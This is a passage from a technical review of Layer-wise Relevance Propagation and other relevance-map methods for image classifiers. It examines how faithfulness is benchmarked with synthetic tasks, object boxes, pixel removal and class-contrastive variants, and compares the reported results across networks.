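The opposing view is that the relevance is faithful because the model uses the patient's sex and would make more mistakes without it. A map that left it out would mislead anyone who needed to know which inputs the model depends on, for instance because some hospitals record those inputs unreliably. The two views rely on different meanings of ground truth, but the definition based on the data also has a separate problem.

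The XOR task shows this difficulty. Each shape is added and subtracted equally often in both classes, so no single pixel is statistically related to the label. If the definition were applied pixel by pixel, the whole image would count as unimportant. Clark and colleagues avoid this by also accepting features that are associated with the label "by construction". One could instead accept pixels that become informative in combination, but that would also include the suppressor, because x2 is informative once x1 is known. The two cases differ in how the images were generated, since the class determines how the two shapes combine but the noise would be present whatever the class. The designer of a synthetic dataset knows how its images were generated, but the user of a photograph often does not know what produced its features.

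Several of the results change their meaning with the definition:

| Result | If relevance should mark evidence for the class | If relevance should mark what the model used |
|---|---|---|
| LRP gives relevance to x2 | Wrong | Right in principle, though the rules disagree on the amount |
| PatternAttribution gives x2 none | Right | Wrong |
| Scores fall on smoothed noise | The methods do worse | Possibly correct, if the networks use the surroundings |
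| Equally accurate networks get different maps | At least one map may mislead | Both maps may be right |
| A map highlights independent noise outside the shape | Wrong | Usually wrong |

Only the last row is much the same under both definitions. Independent noise outside the shape can't help cancel anything, so an ideal classifier for the tasks with fixed shapes would ignore it. A trained network may still give it a little weight by accident. The results on independent noise are therefore more useful for judging faithfulness than the results on smoothed noise, which were the main purpose of the benchmark.

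### Can a map reveal what a network has learned?

The cat and dog experiment in *Feature salience* (2026) tests whether a relevance map can at least distinguish a shortcut from a suppressor. The watermark is a shortcut in networks trained with it mostly on dogs, and may act as a suppressor in networks trained with it on half of all pictures. The table shows how well both groups of networks classified pictures when the watermark was unrelated to the class, and how much importance LRP assigned to each watermark pixel on average, relative to the average pixel in the picture. Each range runs from the value for dog pictures to the value for cat pictures.

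| Watermark in training | Area under the ROC curve | Epsilon rule | Alpha-beta rule (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.79 | 1.84–1.97 | 1.94–2.11 |
| On half of each | 0.89 | 1.65–1.76 | 1.62–1.77 |
| Never | 0.87 | 2.17–2.32 | 2.87–3.18 |

The networks in the top row clearly relied on the watermark, since they reached 0.92 when it still indicated the class. Yet in networks for which the watermark was no shortcut, it received only about 10% less importance under the epsilon rule and 16% less under the alpha-beta rule. These differences are larger than the 3% of explained variance reported earlier might suggest, because that figure pools pictures with and without the watermark. They are still far too small for a user to tell from a single map which kind of network produced it.

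The watermark received the most importance in networks trained on images without one, which makes it hard to read a map as a record of what a network has learned. The map may still be faithful, because an unfamiliar mark can change the output. Clark and colleagues did not compare the watermark's relevance with the change in class score it caused, which would have tested this directly.

They also ran a similar experiment with brightness, using 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and giving the networks hue, lightness and saturation as separate inputs. In one condition, they darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. Networks trained on these pictures had an area under the ROC curve of 0.97, which fell to 0.64 when brightness was unrelated to the class. But with both LRP rules, the lightness channel's share of importance rose with the brightness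 of the test picture in every condition, including the one where no training pictures had been darkened or brightened.

For the epsilon rule, this follows largely from its similarity to gradient×input. The average lightness was 1/3 in darkened pictures and 2/3 in brightened ones, so with the same gradient, the lightness channel would receive twice as much relevance in the brightened pictures. The result with reversed pixel values probably has the same cause. The box rule at the input should be much less sensitive to this reversal, because each pixel's share of the relevance stays the same if the first layer's weights change sign to match.

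Clark and colleagues did not test the box rule. They used default settings partly because tuning a method usually requires masks that users don't have. That is a fair reason not to search for the best-scoring settings, but the box rule needs only the lowest and highest possible pixel values, not masks. Their findings are therefore strong evidence against using LRP with default settings to look for shortcuts, but weaker evidence against using composites with a box rule.

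They suggest supplementing the model with a separate statistical test of whether each feature is associated with the label. Such a test would find no association for the watermark that appears equally often on cats and dogs, but it would find one for the watermark on the Pascal VOC horse images. It would miss both shapes in the XOR task.

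## Photographs: object boxes and pixel removal

Most people use relevance maps on ordinary photographs, where nobody has controlled which pixels carry the evidence, so there is no known correct map to compare against. Researchers use two indirect tests instead. One checks whether relevance falls inside a box drawn around the object, but the network may also use the background. The other removes the pixels that a map marks as important and measures how far the class score falls, but the damaged images are very different from the network's training data.

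### Relevance inside the box

Kohlbrenner and colleagues ran the main comparison of LRP rules using object boxes. They tested VGG-16 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, each labelled with one class. They also tested the shallower CaffeNet on about 10,000 photographs from Pascal VOC 2007, which gave about 15,000 photograph-class pairs because a VOC photograph can show several classes.

The basic measure, μ, is mass accuracy for positive relevance only, with the box as the mask. The average ImageNet box covers 55% of the picture, so an evenly spread map scores 0.55 on average. Kohlbrenner and colleagues therefore also report a weighted score, which multiplies μ by the area of the image divided by the area of the box, so that an evenly spread map scores 1. A box that covers 10% of the image and receives 30% of the relevance has a weighted score of 3, while one that covers 80% scores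 only 1.25 even if it receives all the relevance. The average weighted score thus depends mostly on small objects.

They also checked whether the networks rely on the objects. For every photograph, they painted either the inside of the box or everything outside it in the average colour, and measured the change in the score of the correct class. Covering the object lowered the score more than covering the surroundings did, especially for small objects, even though the surroundings then fill far more of the picture. This is good evidence that, on average, the boxes contain most of what matters. But the surroundings may still have some influence. If they supply a fifth of the evidence for "boat", a faithful map should put about a fifth of its relevance outside the box.

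The composites in the table use an alpha-beta rule only in the convolutional layers. "Small" refers to boxes that cover at most a quarter of the image.

| Method | VOC: weighted | VOC: μ, small | VOC: μ, all | ImageNet: weighted | ImageNet: μ, small | ImageNet: μ, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 2, flat rule at the input | 2.72 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 1.90 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Composite, α = 1 | 2.66 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 1.70 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
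| LRP-0 everywhere | 2.13 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 1.35 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| α = 2 everywhere | 1.84 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 1.70 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Positive-only everywhere | 1.49 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 1.61 | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1.94 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 1.64 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Evenly spread map | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.55 |

The published ImageNet results list the rule with α = 2 twice. The row with a weighted score of 1.80 is probably for the composite with α = 2 and no flat rule.

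Kohlbrenner and colleagues conclude that composites clearly and consistently beat single rules. This holds on Pascal VOC, where even the weakest composite had a weighted score of 2.48, against 2.13 for the best single rule. On ImageNet it holds only for the composites with α = 2. The composite with α = 1 scored 1.704, almost the same as the single rule with α = 2, which scored 1.702. When objects of all sizes count equally, the composite with α = 1 did slightly worse than the positive-only rule applied at every layer.

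Among the single rules, LRP-0 beat the positive-only rule on Pascal VOC but lost to it on ImageNet. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute LRP-0's poor result on ImageNet to the depth of VGG-16, because the gradient becomes noisier with depth. They attribute the weakness of the alpha-beta rules on Pascal VOC to photographs containing several classes, since these rules tend to highlight every object. Both explanations fit the theory, but the network and the photographs both differed between the two tests, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

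Most ImageNet photographs have one main object, so object boxes and blurring the highest-ranked patches are equally weak tests of whether a map responds to the target class. Guided backpropagation highlights much the same areas whatever the class, yet its μ of 0.710 over all object sizes was second to the best composite's 0.714.

### Removing the most relevant pixels

Bach and colleagues proposed pixel flipping along with LRP in 2015. It replaces the pixels of an image in order of relevance and tracks the class score, which should fall quickly if the map is faithful. Samek, Binder and colleagues extended the idea from pixels to regions in *Evaluating the Visualization of What a Deep Neural Network Has Learned* (2017). The test works as follows:

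1. Divide the image into patches and rank them by their relevance.
2. Replace the most relevant patch with a filling, such as a plain colour, and record the class score.
3. Continue with the next patch until all patches, or a fixed number of them, are gone.
4. Repeat with a fresh copy of the image, starting from the least relevant patch.

If *f*(*x*ₖ) is the score after *k* of *L* replacements, the area over the first curve is the average of *f*(*x*₀) − *f*(*x*ₖ) for *k* = 0 to *L*. The area between the curves is the average gap between the score when the least relevant patches are replaced first and the score when the most relevant patches are replaced first.

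Suppose an image has a score of 10, to which patches A, B and C contribute 6, 3 and 1. If a map ranks the patches correctly, the scores are 10, 4, 1, 0 as patches are removed from most to least relevant, and 10, 9, 6, 0 as they are removed from least to most relevant. The gaps between these two curves are 0, 5, 5 and 0, so the area between them, measured as the average gap, is 2.5. If a map ranks B above A, the curves are 10, 7, 1, 0 and 10, 9, 3, 0, and the area falls to 1. Reversing the correct ranking gives −2.5, and random rankings average zero.

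The test uses only the order of the patches, so a map that assigned them 100, 2 and 1 would get the same result as one that assigned them 6, 3 and 1. Like the removal of single bird parts, the test can also be misleading when either of two patches is enough for the prediction. Removing the first patch then has no effect, and the test attributes the whole effect to the second.

### How the filling changes the ranking

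When grey squares replace parts of a photograph, the score may fall because the squares remove evidence or because the network reacts badly to the squares themselves. The hand-built network in *AttributionLab* reacted badly to black.

Measuring the area between the curves partly corrects for the effect of the fill itself. If every filled patch lowered the score by the same amount regardless of location, both curves would fall equally and the area between them would not change. But the damage also depends on how the removed pixels are arranged. A thousand black pixels scattered singly over a dog disturb edges and textures everywhere, while one block of the same size leaves the rest of the dog intact.

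Results from Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, suggest that this matters a great deal. They tested maps of ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs by deleting pixels (setting them to zero) and by inserting pixels into an image of zeros. Both procedures start with the most relevant pixel, and each is scored by the area under the curve of the class probability. Inserting the *n* most relevant pixels gives the same image as deleting all the less relevant ones, so the insertion score minus the deletion score is the area between two removal curves, one for removing the least relevant pixels first and one for removing the most relevant first.

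| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP variant by Otsuki and colleagues | 56.3% | 1.8% | 54.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 49.7% | 12.6% | 37.1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 11.5% | 5.7% | 5.7 |
| LRP baseline | 9.5% | 8.3% | 1.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 5.2% | 6.2% | −1.1 |

On this measure, integrated gradients did no better than a random order. Its deletion score was half that of Grad-CAM (lower is better), but its insertion score was only about a tenth as high (higher is better). Scattered pixels would produce this pattern even if they were well chosen, because deleting them quickly ruins the picture, while inserting them into an empty image produces nothing recognisable. Grad-CAM inserts whole regions, so part of an object soon appears.

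A second result supports this. Otsuki and colleagues round their maps to eight levels because the unrounded ones concentrate too much on irrelevant regions. In one comparison, rounding raised the difference from 0.376 to 0.510. Rounding can give two pixels the same value but never reverses their order, so the whole gain must come from how the test orders pixels with equal values. If it took them row by row, for example, it would remove connected areas. Without rounding, the LRP variant in this comparison scored about the same as Grad-CAM, which had 0.371. The large lead in the table is therefore weak evidence for the propagation rule.

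The filling can also favour some methods. If the filling is zero, replacing a pixel that is already zero changes nothing. Gradient×input and the epsilon rule give such pixels no relevance, so they agree with the test by construction. Zero may be black or the average colour, depending on how the network's input is prepared.

Several remedies reduce these distortions, though each has a cost:

- Blurring the patch keeps its colours and removes its texture. Binder, Weber and colleagues chose this filling in their 2022 experiments because it makes the altered patches stand out less. But blurring barely changes a patch of snow, so a network that relies on the whiteness of snow will seem to ignore it.
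- A generative model can paint something plausible into the gap. It may also restore the object from what is left of it, and then the removal has no effect.
- Training on altered images makes them familiar, as in the experiment with rendered birds. For a network that already exists, this means testing a retrained network instead of the one in use.
- Larger patches reduce the effect of scattered pixels, because the test then ranks average relevance over an area. They also hide differences in fine detail.

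Since no filling is neutral, a ranking of rules is more convincing if it holds for several fillings and patch sizes.

### Merging layers and searching for rules

Pahde and colleagues applied both kinds of test to four ImageNet networks, before and after merging the batch-normalisation layers into neighbouring layers. They used photographs from 50 classes, with object boxes to test localisation and blurring to remove pixels. They also compared the map for the correct class with the map for another class chosen at random. A similarity of 1 means the map did not change.

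Merging is hardest in DenseNet-121, where each block receives the outputs of all earlier blocks and the normalisation comes before a ReLU and a convolution. The normalisation can't simply move into an earlier convolution, because that convolution's output also feeds other blocks. Pahde and colleagues instead swap the normalisation and the ReLU, so that the normalisation comes directly before the next convolution and can merge with it. The swap requires a modified ReLU. Let *z* be the value that the normalisation turns into zero. If the normalisation's scale is positive, replacing every value below *z* with *z* before the normalisation has the same effect as applying the ordinary ReLU after it.

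The table gives the scores before and after merging. Excitation Backprop uses the positive-only rule in every layer. EpsilonPlus uses it only in the convolutional layers, where the third method uses α = 2, β = 1 instead.

| Network and method | Pixel removal | Mass accuracy | Similarity to the map for another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, Excitation Backprop | 0.35 → 0.36 | 0.68 → 0.70 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
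| VGG-16, α = 2 | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.59 → 0.66 |
| VGG-16, EpsilonPlus | 0.36 → 0.39 | 0.64 → 0.71 | 0.57 → 0.54 |
| ResNet-18, Excitation Backprop | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.66 → 0.67 | 0.97 → 0.97 |
| ResNet-18, α = 2 | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.65 → 0.61 |
| ResNet-18, EpsilonPlus | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.65 → 0.69 | 0.70 → 0.70 |
| EfficientNet-B0, Excitation Backprop | 0.24 → 0.27 | 0.79 → 0.72 | 0.99 → 1.00 |
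| EfficientNet-B0, α = 2 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.79 → 0.73 | 0.57 → 0.51 |
| EfficientNet-B0, EpsilonPlus | 0.28 → 0.30 | 0.69 → 0.79 | 0.61 → 0.65 |
| DenseNet-121, Excitation Backprop | 0.15 → 0.31 | 0.53 → 0.73 | 0.75 → 0.89 |
| DenseNet-121, α = 2 | 0.25 → 0.33 | 0.68 → 0.81 | 0.40 → 0.44 |
| DenseNet-121, EpsilonPlus | 0.26 → 0.33 | 0.71 → 0.77 | 0.39 → 0.48 |

Merging helped most in DenseNet, where unmerged maps often concentrated on small groups of pixels that had little effect on the network's output. It clearly worsened the results of the rule with α = 2 in EfficientNet. EpsilonPlus was the only method that merging never made worse on either test.

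The last column shows that, in VGG-16, the positive-only rule gave practically the same map for the correct class and for a random one, as the convergence theorem predicts. Yet its scores for pixel removal and mass accuracy were only slightly lower than those of EpsilonPlus, so neither test detected that its maps barely depend on the class.

Pahde and colleagues also repeated the measurements on the rendered scenes of CLEVR-XAI, using the LRP configuration that Arras and colleagues had found best. For simple questions, merging raised mass accuracy from 0.75 to 0.83 and left rank accuracy at 0.70. For complex questions, mass accuracy rose from 0.79 to 0.86 and rank accuracy from 0.54 to 0.63. Excitation Backprop got worse, with mass accuracy on simple questions falling from 0.76 to 0.70. Arras and colleagues had reached 0.85 on simple questions and found no benefit from merging, so LRP's gain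 may partly reflect how Pahde and colleagues' software treats an unmerged normalisation layer.

On these scenes, the maps for the right answer and for a random one had a similarity of 0.98 to 1.00. This supports the earlier interpretation of the benchmark, that the map depends on the question but hardly on the answer being explained.

In a separate experiment, Pahde and colleagues searched for the best gamma rule in each part of a VGG-13 network. They divided the layers into four groups (early, middle and late convolutions, and fully connected layers) and tried six values of γ from 0 to 10 in each. They tested all 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations with and without merging. Large values in the early convolutions gave good results for pixel removal, localisation and sparseness, since they reduced noise. This agrees with the grid tests, where small values of γ gave poor maps at the input. The γ of the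 early convolutions largely determined how stable the maps were under small changes to the image, while the γ of the fully connected layers most affected how much the maps depended on the class.

No combination was best on every measure, and the best and worst combinations for each measure produced visibly different maps. The curves average over all settings of the other groups, so they can hide settings that work only together. The search helps identify which layers matter for which property, but it doesn't yield one set of values to copy to another network.

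### Negative evidence in newer networks

Binder and colleagues added pixel-removal tests to the 2026 version of their study of value bounds. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks: ResNet-50, the more recent convolutional network EfficientNetV2-S, and SwinV2-T, a transformer that applies attention within small windows of the image. They found that the maps were less faithful when β was too large in the alpha-beta rule or when γ was too small in the gamma rule. They present the results as curves without a table of scores, so the size of the effect is harder to judge than its direction.

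Their theory helps to explain the result for β. For a network with *n* layers and a starting relevance of 1, Binder and colleagues prove that the range of relevance values is at most

2ⁿ⁻¹ · (1 + 2β) · (1 + β)ⁿ⁻¹ for β > 0, and 1 for β = 0.

With 16 layers and β = 1, this limit is about 3.2 billion. Real maps stay far below it, but positive and negative relevance can grow together from layer to layer, as in the toy network with two objects. The positive-only rule prevents this growth.

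*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) describes a way to choose β separately for each neuron. If the positive contributions add up to P and the negative ones to −N, the method sets β/(1 + β) = N/P, so β = N/(P − N), with an upper limit of 3. Below that limit, the alpha-beta rule gives each input a share equal to its contribution divided by P − N, which is exactly LRP-0 without a bias. The limit takes effect only when N exceeds three quarters of P, so the adaptive rule is LRP-0 with a cap on the large shares that arise when contributions nearly cancel.

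The gamma rule divides by (1 + γ)P − N, which is zero when N is 1 + γ times P. This can't happen for an active ReLU neuron without a bias, because its P is always larger than its N. But many layers in newer networks have no ReLU directly after them, so their neurons can have negative outputs. With γ = 0.25, the denominator is zero when N is 1.25 times P, which can easily happen. With γ = 1,000, N would have to be 1,001 times P. This probably explains why γ = 10 was too low for SwinV2-T in an example from Binder and colleagues, while 1,000 was appropriate.

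The gamma rule was not always stable, even with γ = 1,000. For each photograph, Binder and colleagues averaged the maps of two separate sets of 25 noisy copies, then rescaled the two averages and compared them. In EfficientNetV2-S and SwinV2-T, the averages for the gamma rule differed about five times as much as those for the gradient. A few maps with very large values could cause this by dominating an average. The positive-only rule and a modified gamma rule that adjusts itself automatically were more stable than the gradient in both networks. A stable map isn't necessarily faithful, since a map that ignored the network would be perfectly stable.

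### Shortcuts and attention

In a residual network, relevance must be divided wherever a shortcut joins the main branch. Otsuki and colleagues use the positive-only rule in the layers and divide relevance at each junction in proportion to the absolute values of the two inputs. Suppose the shortcut supplies 5 and the branch −3, so the sum is 2. Dividing in proportion to the signed values would give shares of 2.5 and −1.5. The absolute values give 5/8 and 3/8, so the branch receives positive relevance although it lowered the sum. Bach and colleagues had already pointed out this fault in dividing by absolute value.

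In pixel removal, this division scored 0.545 and an equal split scored 0.517. Sending all relevance through the main branch wherever the shortcut left its input unchanged scored 0.510, so letting relevance pass through the shortcuts seems to help. But the gain of 0.035 over the main-branch method is about a quarter of the gain from rounding the map, and Otsuki and colleagues did not report a division by signed values in this comparison.

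Transformers need further rules because they multiply activations with one another, apply a softmax inside each attention layer and normalise every vector. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) derived rules for these steps from deep Taylor decomposition. An older variant, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and sends no relevance through the softmax. Achtibat and colleagues found that in vision transformers, both approaches gave noisy maps when they used the epsilon rule in every layer, and that the gamma rule made the maps substantially more faithful. They list the need to adjust γ as a limitation.

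Studies disagree on whether relevance should pass through the softmax. Achtibat and colleagues found their AttnLRP rules more faithful than CP-LRP. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* compared maps with the effect of removing one input at a time and found better agreement when relevance bypassed the softmax, particularly in the middle and late layers. It also proves that AttnLRP's rules for products violate implementation invariance. For example, suppose a rule gives each factor of a product half the relevance. If a network computes *x*·(*y*·*z*), *x* receives a half and *z* a quarter, but if it computes the same product as (*x*·*y*)·*z*, *x* receives a quarter and *z* a half.

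*HiLRP* (2026), a later method for vision transformers, leaves out the softmax and uses γ = 0.25 in all linear and convolutional layers. This need not contradict the result for SwinV2-T, because the formulas differ. *HiLRP* uses γ to amplify positive weights, while Binder and colleagues use it to amplify positive contributions. The two are equivalent in a ReLU network, where activations are never negative. In a transformer, an activation of −2 and a weight of 1 make a contribution of −2, which is amplified in *HiLRP* but not in Binder and colleagues' method. Values of γ from the two methods are therefore not comparable.

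Relevance conservation can't show which value of γ is right either, since *HiLRP* conserves relevance for every γ. It can reveal software errors, though. Multiplying all inputs of a normalisation layer by the same number leaves its output practically unchanged, so the gradient×input values of its inputs add up to zero. If the software misses a normalisation layer and applies the ordinary gradient there, the relevance of each patch sums to zero at that layer and the rest of the map is wrong, without any error message. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) tries to avoid needing a new rule for every type of layer by defining rules for the basic operations that make up all layers, such as addition and multiplication.

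### Why boxes and pixel removal can prefer different rules

The object-box test penalises all relevance on the background, while pixel removal rewards it if the network uses the background. Suppose a network's score of 10 for "husky" comes from the snow behind the dog (4), the dog's face (3), its body (2) and its legs (1). A map with exactly these values has a mass accuracy of 0.6, and the area over its removal curve is 6.0. A map that leaves out the snow has a perfect mass accuracy of 1, but its area is 4.8. If one rule tends to suppress the background and another preserves it, the two tests will rank the rules in opposite orders.

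The tests can also disagree when the network uses only the object, because mass accuracy depends on how much relevance each pixel receives, while pixel removal depends only on how the pixels are ranked. Squaring every value of a non-negative map changes its mass accuracy but not its removal curve. A rule that gives the strongest pixels even more relevance can therefore improve mass accuracy without improving the pixel removal result.

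The results from Pahde and colleagues fit this explanation. In the merged VGG-16, the composite with α = 2 had a mass accuracy of 0.77 and EpsilonPlus 0.71, but both scored 0.39 for pixel removal. EpsilonPlus had the higher rank accuracy, 0.71 to 0.67, and rank accuracy, like pixel removal, depends only on the order of the pixels. ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 showed the same reversal between mass and rank accuracy. Choosing a rule by mass accuracy alone would favor α = 2 for these three networks, although the pixel removal results give little or no reason to prefer it.

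## Images with several or ambiguous objects

One test of relevance maps uses a photograph of a zebra beside an elephant and checks whether the map for each class marks only that animal. Many LRP maps fail this test because they mark both animals for either class. Whether that makes them unfaithful depends on how the network uses the two animals. Some images also have no single correct object.

### When there is a correct object

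In an image of a zebra and an elephant, a faithful map for "zebra" should assign each animal relevance that matches its effect on the zebra score. If removing the elephant leaves that score unchanged, the elephant should have a net relevance of zero, and "relevance on the correct object" is a sound criterion. If the elephant lowers the score, its relevance should be negative. If it raises the score, for instance because many zebra pictures in training had elephants in the background, a map that leaves it blank is wrong.

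When an image contains two zebras, the class label does not determine how relevance should be divided between them. Both animals contribute if the network averages its evidence over all positions, but the less conspicuous one may contribute nothing if the network keeps only the strongest evidence. If one zebra is enough for a high score, removing either changes the score little, although removing both would lower it sharply. We can use a mask that covers both animals to check whether relevance stays off the background, but not whether it is divided correctly between them. The disconnected grids avoided this problem because only one of the two photographs of the same class could affect the score.

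A single dog can also be evidence for two classes. Pointed ears and thick fur probably raise both the "husky" score and the "malamute" score. Faithful maps for these classes should mark mostly the same pixels and differ only where the breeds differ, so similar maps are not necessarily unfaithful. But because the dog is the correct object for both classes, a map can find it without responding to the class at all.

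### How little the maps change with the class

In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) computed maps for the ImageNet networks AlexNet, VGG16 and GoogLeNet. They used the box rule in the first layer and the positive-only rule in all the others. For each photograph, they made one map for each of the three highest-scoring classes and a fourth for ten classes together, drawn at random from the top hundred. The four maps were almost identical.

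They attribute the similarity between maps for different classes to the pattern of active neurons and max-pooling winners, which lets relevance reach much the same pixels whichever class is explained. This pattern can't be the full explanation, because the same neurons are active under LRP-0, whose maps change more between classes. The amounts of relevance must also become similar across classes, and rank-one convergence explains why they do under the positive-only rule.

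In November 2026, Gibaru and Nyiri compared six rules on VGG-16, using each rule throughout the network. Two were LRP-0 and the positive-only rule. The other four were:

- The alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1, modified for neurons whose contributions all have the same sign. The usual version doubles a neuron's relevance if it has no negative contributions, while the modified one passes on exactly what the neuron received.
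- An activity-weighted rule. The more active a neuron is compared with the most active one in its layer, the more of its relevance goes to the inputs that excited it. The rest goes to the inputs that inhibited it, also as positive relevance.
- Sinkhorn relevance propagation, a new method that adjusts the flow of relevance through all layers together. It looks for the flow closest to the network's positive contributions that still conserves relevance.
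- A signed version of the Sinkhorn method, which treats negative contributions as evidence against the class.

The patch-removal test used 200 photographs from Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily recognised classes. The object-coverage test used 200 pet photographs with outlines of the animals. A third test compared two rankings of the pixels by absolute relevance in 50 other Imagenette photographs, one for the predicted class and one for the class with the second-highest score. The last column gives the rank correlation between the two.

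| Rule | Share of the score left to biases | Patch removal | Mass accuracy | Correlation between first and second class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 92% | 0.053 | 0.736 | 0.76 |
| Positive-only | 16% | 0.431 | 0.816 | 1.00 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, modified | 32% | 0.431 | 0.855 | 1.00 |
| Activity-weighted | 10% | 0.419 | 0.785 | 1.00 |
| Sinkhorn | 9% | 0.329 | 0.642 | 1.00 |
| Sinkhorn, signed | 40% | 0.427 | 0.820 | 1.00 |
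| Random map | – | −0.001 | 0.577 | – |

Every rule except LRP-0 ranked the pixels almost identically for the two classes. Gibaru and Nyiri point out that the class enters only through the weights of the output layer, but this also holds for LRP-0, whose shares in the lower layers depend only on the activations and weights. The rules differ in how much of the initial difference between the classes they preserve through the lower layers.

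These correlations are limited evidence. They use absolute values, so a map and its exact negative would have a correlation of 1. The runner-up for a photograph of a spaniel is probably another breed of dog, so many of these pairs of maps should be similar. Each LRP-0 map is a gradient multiplied by the same pixel values, which raises the correlation, but noise in the gradients may lower it. The lower value for LRP-0 therefore does not show that it separates the classes correctly. The study did not test composites, whose maps for different classes were clearly less alike in other experiments on VGG-16.

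### How a map can ignore the class and still score well

The positive-only rule tied for the best patch-removal score in this comparison, even though its maps hardly changed from class to class. Gibaru and Nyiri note that patch removal gives high scores to maps that cover the object, as in the earlier tests on photographs with one main object.

The same can happen with two animals. Suppose an image has ten patches. Two show a zebra and add 5 points each to the zebra score. Two show an elephant and six show background, and these eight add nothing to that score. A perfect map ranks the zebra patches first, and the average gap between its two removal curves is 7.3. A map that ignores the class might rank the patches zebra, elephant, zebra, elephant, then background. Its gap is 6.4, or 88% of the perfect result, because it still ranks the background last. If the elephant patches add 5 points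 each to the elephant score and the same map is used to explain that class, the gap is 4.5. A study that explains only the predicted class would not measure this lower gap.

### Contrastive LRP

Gu and colleagues proposed to remove what the maps for different classes have in common. Their method, contrastive LRP, works as follows for the class "zebra":

1. Compute the ordinary map R, starting from the zebra score S.
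2. Set up an opposing concept, "non-zebra", and give it the same total S. In the version called CLRP1, each of the other N − 1 classes starts with S/(N − 1). In CLRP2, the zebra neuron starts with S, but its incoming weights have the opposite sign.
3. Propagate this relevance down to the pixels to get a second map, R_dual.
4. Subtract the second map from the first and set negative values to zero:

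R_CLRP = max(0, R − R_dual)

If relevance is conserved, R and R_dual have the same total, so their difference adds up to zero. The final map keeps only the positive part of this difference and no longer adds up to the zebra score. With the positive-only rule, reversing the weights sends relevance to the neurons that count against "zebra", so CLRP2 compares the evidence for a class with the evidence against it, rather than one class with another.

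The toy network with objects A and B shows why subtraction can work. After three layers of the positive-only rule, A has 50.4% of the relevance in its own map and 49.6% in the map for B. Subtracting the map for B from the map for A leaves 0.8 percentage points on A and −0.8 on B, so after step 4 all the relevance is on A. The ordinary map contained information about the class, but too little to see. The contrastive map consists entirely of these small differences, so it is more vulnerable to small errors in the two original maps.

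On photographs with zebras and elephants, the ordinary VGG16 maps for the two classes looked the same, but both contrastive versions separated the animals, even when a photograph showed a herd of each. Gu and colleagues report that, in a large number of such images, the contrastive maps always differed between classes but did not always make sense. Maps for similar classes also stayed similar.

Their numerical tests are less informative. They covered a 9-by-9-pixel patch around the most relevant pixel in each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs and measured how much the activation of the correct class fell.

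| Network | Random | LRP | CLRP1 | CLRP2 | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.077 | 0.162 | 0.209 | 0.203 | 0.184 |
| VGG16 | 0.081 | 0.371 | 0.384 | 0.391 | 0.448 |

Subtraction helped a lot on AlexNet but only slightly on VGG16, where guided backpropagation did best. Since guided backpropagation highlights nearly the same areas for every class, this test can't be measuring sensitivity to the class.

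A smaller experiment with single neurons is better designed. Gu and colleagues used a picture of a toyshop and eight active neurons in VGG16's first fully connected layer. LRP gave almost the same map for all eight, while CLRP2 highlighted different toys, such as a lion for one neuron and a gorilla for another. They covered the patch chosen for each neuron and measured the effect on all eight. The neuron whose patch was covered often showed the largest fall. Unlike the test on the correct class, this experiment tests whether a patch matters more to its own neuron than to the others.

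### Softmax-gradient LRP

CLRP1 penalises all other classes equally. With 1,000 classes, "elephant" receives about 0.1% of the penalty even if an elephant fills half the picture, the same as "teapot". Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, instead weight each class by its probability. They start from the derivative of the target's probability with respect to every class score. If pₜ is the probability of the target class and pₙ that of another class *n*, the steps are:

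1. Run the image through the network and compute all probabilities.
2. Give the target class a relevance of pₜ(1 − pₜ).
3. Give every other class a relevance of −pₜpₙ.
4. Propagate everything together, with the positive-only rule in the hidden layers and the box rule at the input.
5. Set negative pixel values to zero.

Suppose the network assigns 0.6 to "zebra", 0.3 to "elephant" and 0.1 to all other classes together. For the target "zebra", the starting values are 0.24 for "zebra", −0.18 for "elephant" and −0.06 for the rest. They add up to zero, as in CLRP1, but "elephant" accounts for three quarters of the penalty.

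Iwana and colleagues compared the methods on VGG16 by covering the most relevant patch, from 1 to 9 pixels wide, and recording the target's probability. For the correct class, covering the patch chosen by the softmax-gradient version of LRP lowered the probability more than covering the patch chosen by LRP or CLRP, at every size. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, did slightly better than the softmax-gradient version for patches at least 5 pixels wide.

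Iwana and colleagues then tested explanations of the class with the second-highest probability, which is harder because the most prominent object often belongs to another class. Softmax-gradient LRP did best at every patch size, and Guided Grad-CAM fell behind CLRP. Covering the patch chosen by ordinary LRP raised the probability of the second class, as covering a random patch did. The researchers infer that the most relevant pixel in these LRP maps lay on the object from the most probable class.

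This is good evidence that the ordinary maps are a poor guide to the second class, but the test somewhat favours the new method, because hiding part of a zebra raises the probability of "elephant" even if the elephant score does not change. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (2025) makes a similar objection to a related method, that propagating from a probability obviously beats propagating from a class score when probability is the measure. Recording the class score as well would have shown whether the patch held evidence for the second class.

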